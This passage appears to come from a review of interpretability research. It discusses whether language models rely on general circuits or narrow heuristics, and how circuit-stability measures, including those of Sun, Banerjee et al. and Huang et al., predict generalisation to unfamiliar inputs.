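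The two readings differ less than they seem to. If only certain wordings activate a general circuit, the model relies on a narrow rule to activate it, and is no more reliable on unfamiliar wordings than that rule is. Queloz and Beckmann account for this by distinguishing the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its circuits are) from its hold (how reliably those circuits determine the output). Evidence for the heuristics reading often shows that the hold is weak, but leaves open whether the model also lacks depth.

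The weakness of this argument is that almost any failure could be blamed on an unused mechanism. To make the claim testable, researchers have to show that the mechanism exists and that using it properly would correct the errors. The bracket experiment is good evidence of this because amplifying components does not give the model the answer. The experiment with redirected inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium is weaker evidence because the researchers had to know the right colour to redirect the heads.

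The name circuit is wrongly applied to prompts with two repeated names. It is active, but its first step responds to both names. When Llama adds months, the mechanism works but a later step fails, as the model often forms the right sum and then names the wrong month. In the colour task, head 19.15 can outweigh other mover heads by promoting "brown". These three failures would be hard to tell apart from the answers alone.

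### Does a stable circuit predict success on unfamiliar inputs?

If a model has a general procedure, it should use similar components on every version of a problem. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. Sun divides a task into subtasks and gives every edge $e$ a score $c_s(e)$ for each subtask $s$, equal to the average rise in the model's error when that edge is ablated. The stability of the circuit is the average rank correlation $\rho$ between the scores for two subtasks:

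$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right]$$

If the task can be divided in several ways, the lowest result counts. Using all the scores avoids an arbitrary cutoff for which edges belong to the circuit.

Sun first applied the measure to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. The circuits formed about five families, and sums with the longer number first were in a different family from those with it second. A general method for addition should work equally well in either order, but Gemma was more accurate with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20%. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. These results are correlations, and reversing the order also changes each digit's position in the prompt, which could alter the circuit even if the procedure stayed the same.

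A second experiment tested logical expressions in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brackets cannot change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but adding them changed the circuit and lowered accuracy by 40%. Brackets can change the value of expressions that also contain "and" or "or". Adding them to these expressions also changed the circuit, but accuracy held up. The change in circuit therefore came with lower accuracy only where brackets should have made no difference, and comparing circuits could not identify those expressions without knowledge of how brackets work.

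Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, built both halves of the test into one score. They studied image classifiers, including one type of transformer, and extracted a circuit for each class of object in different styles of image. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, the score for $c$ classes is

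$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

A classifier scores well if its circuit for dogs stays the same when the image style changes and differs from its circuit for horses. Across 48 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on activations. This is the most direct evidence that models with stable circuits generalise better, but it comes from vision models. Language models perform many more kinds of task, and it is harder to say which prompts should count as the same class.

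Both of these measures describe a model's average behaviour, but Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether individual answers were right. They used tasks where researchers had already identified an intermediate result that the model computes, such as whether a price is above a lower limit. For each new prompt, they took the model's representation of this result and inserted it into familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had on the new prompt, the known mechanism had probably produced that answer, so they predicted that it was right.

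The new prompts included names from other languages in the name task and prices in lira instead of dollars. Across five tasks, this method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It works only where someone has already found the mechanism, and it would underrate a right answer that the model reached through a different mechanism. Its success suggests that in these tasks, right answers to unfamiliar prompts usually came from the same mechanism as right answers to familiar ones.
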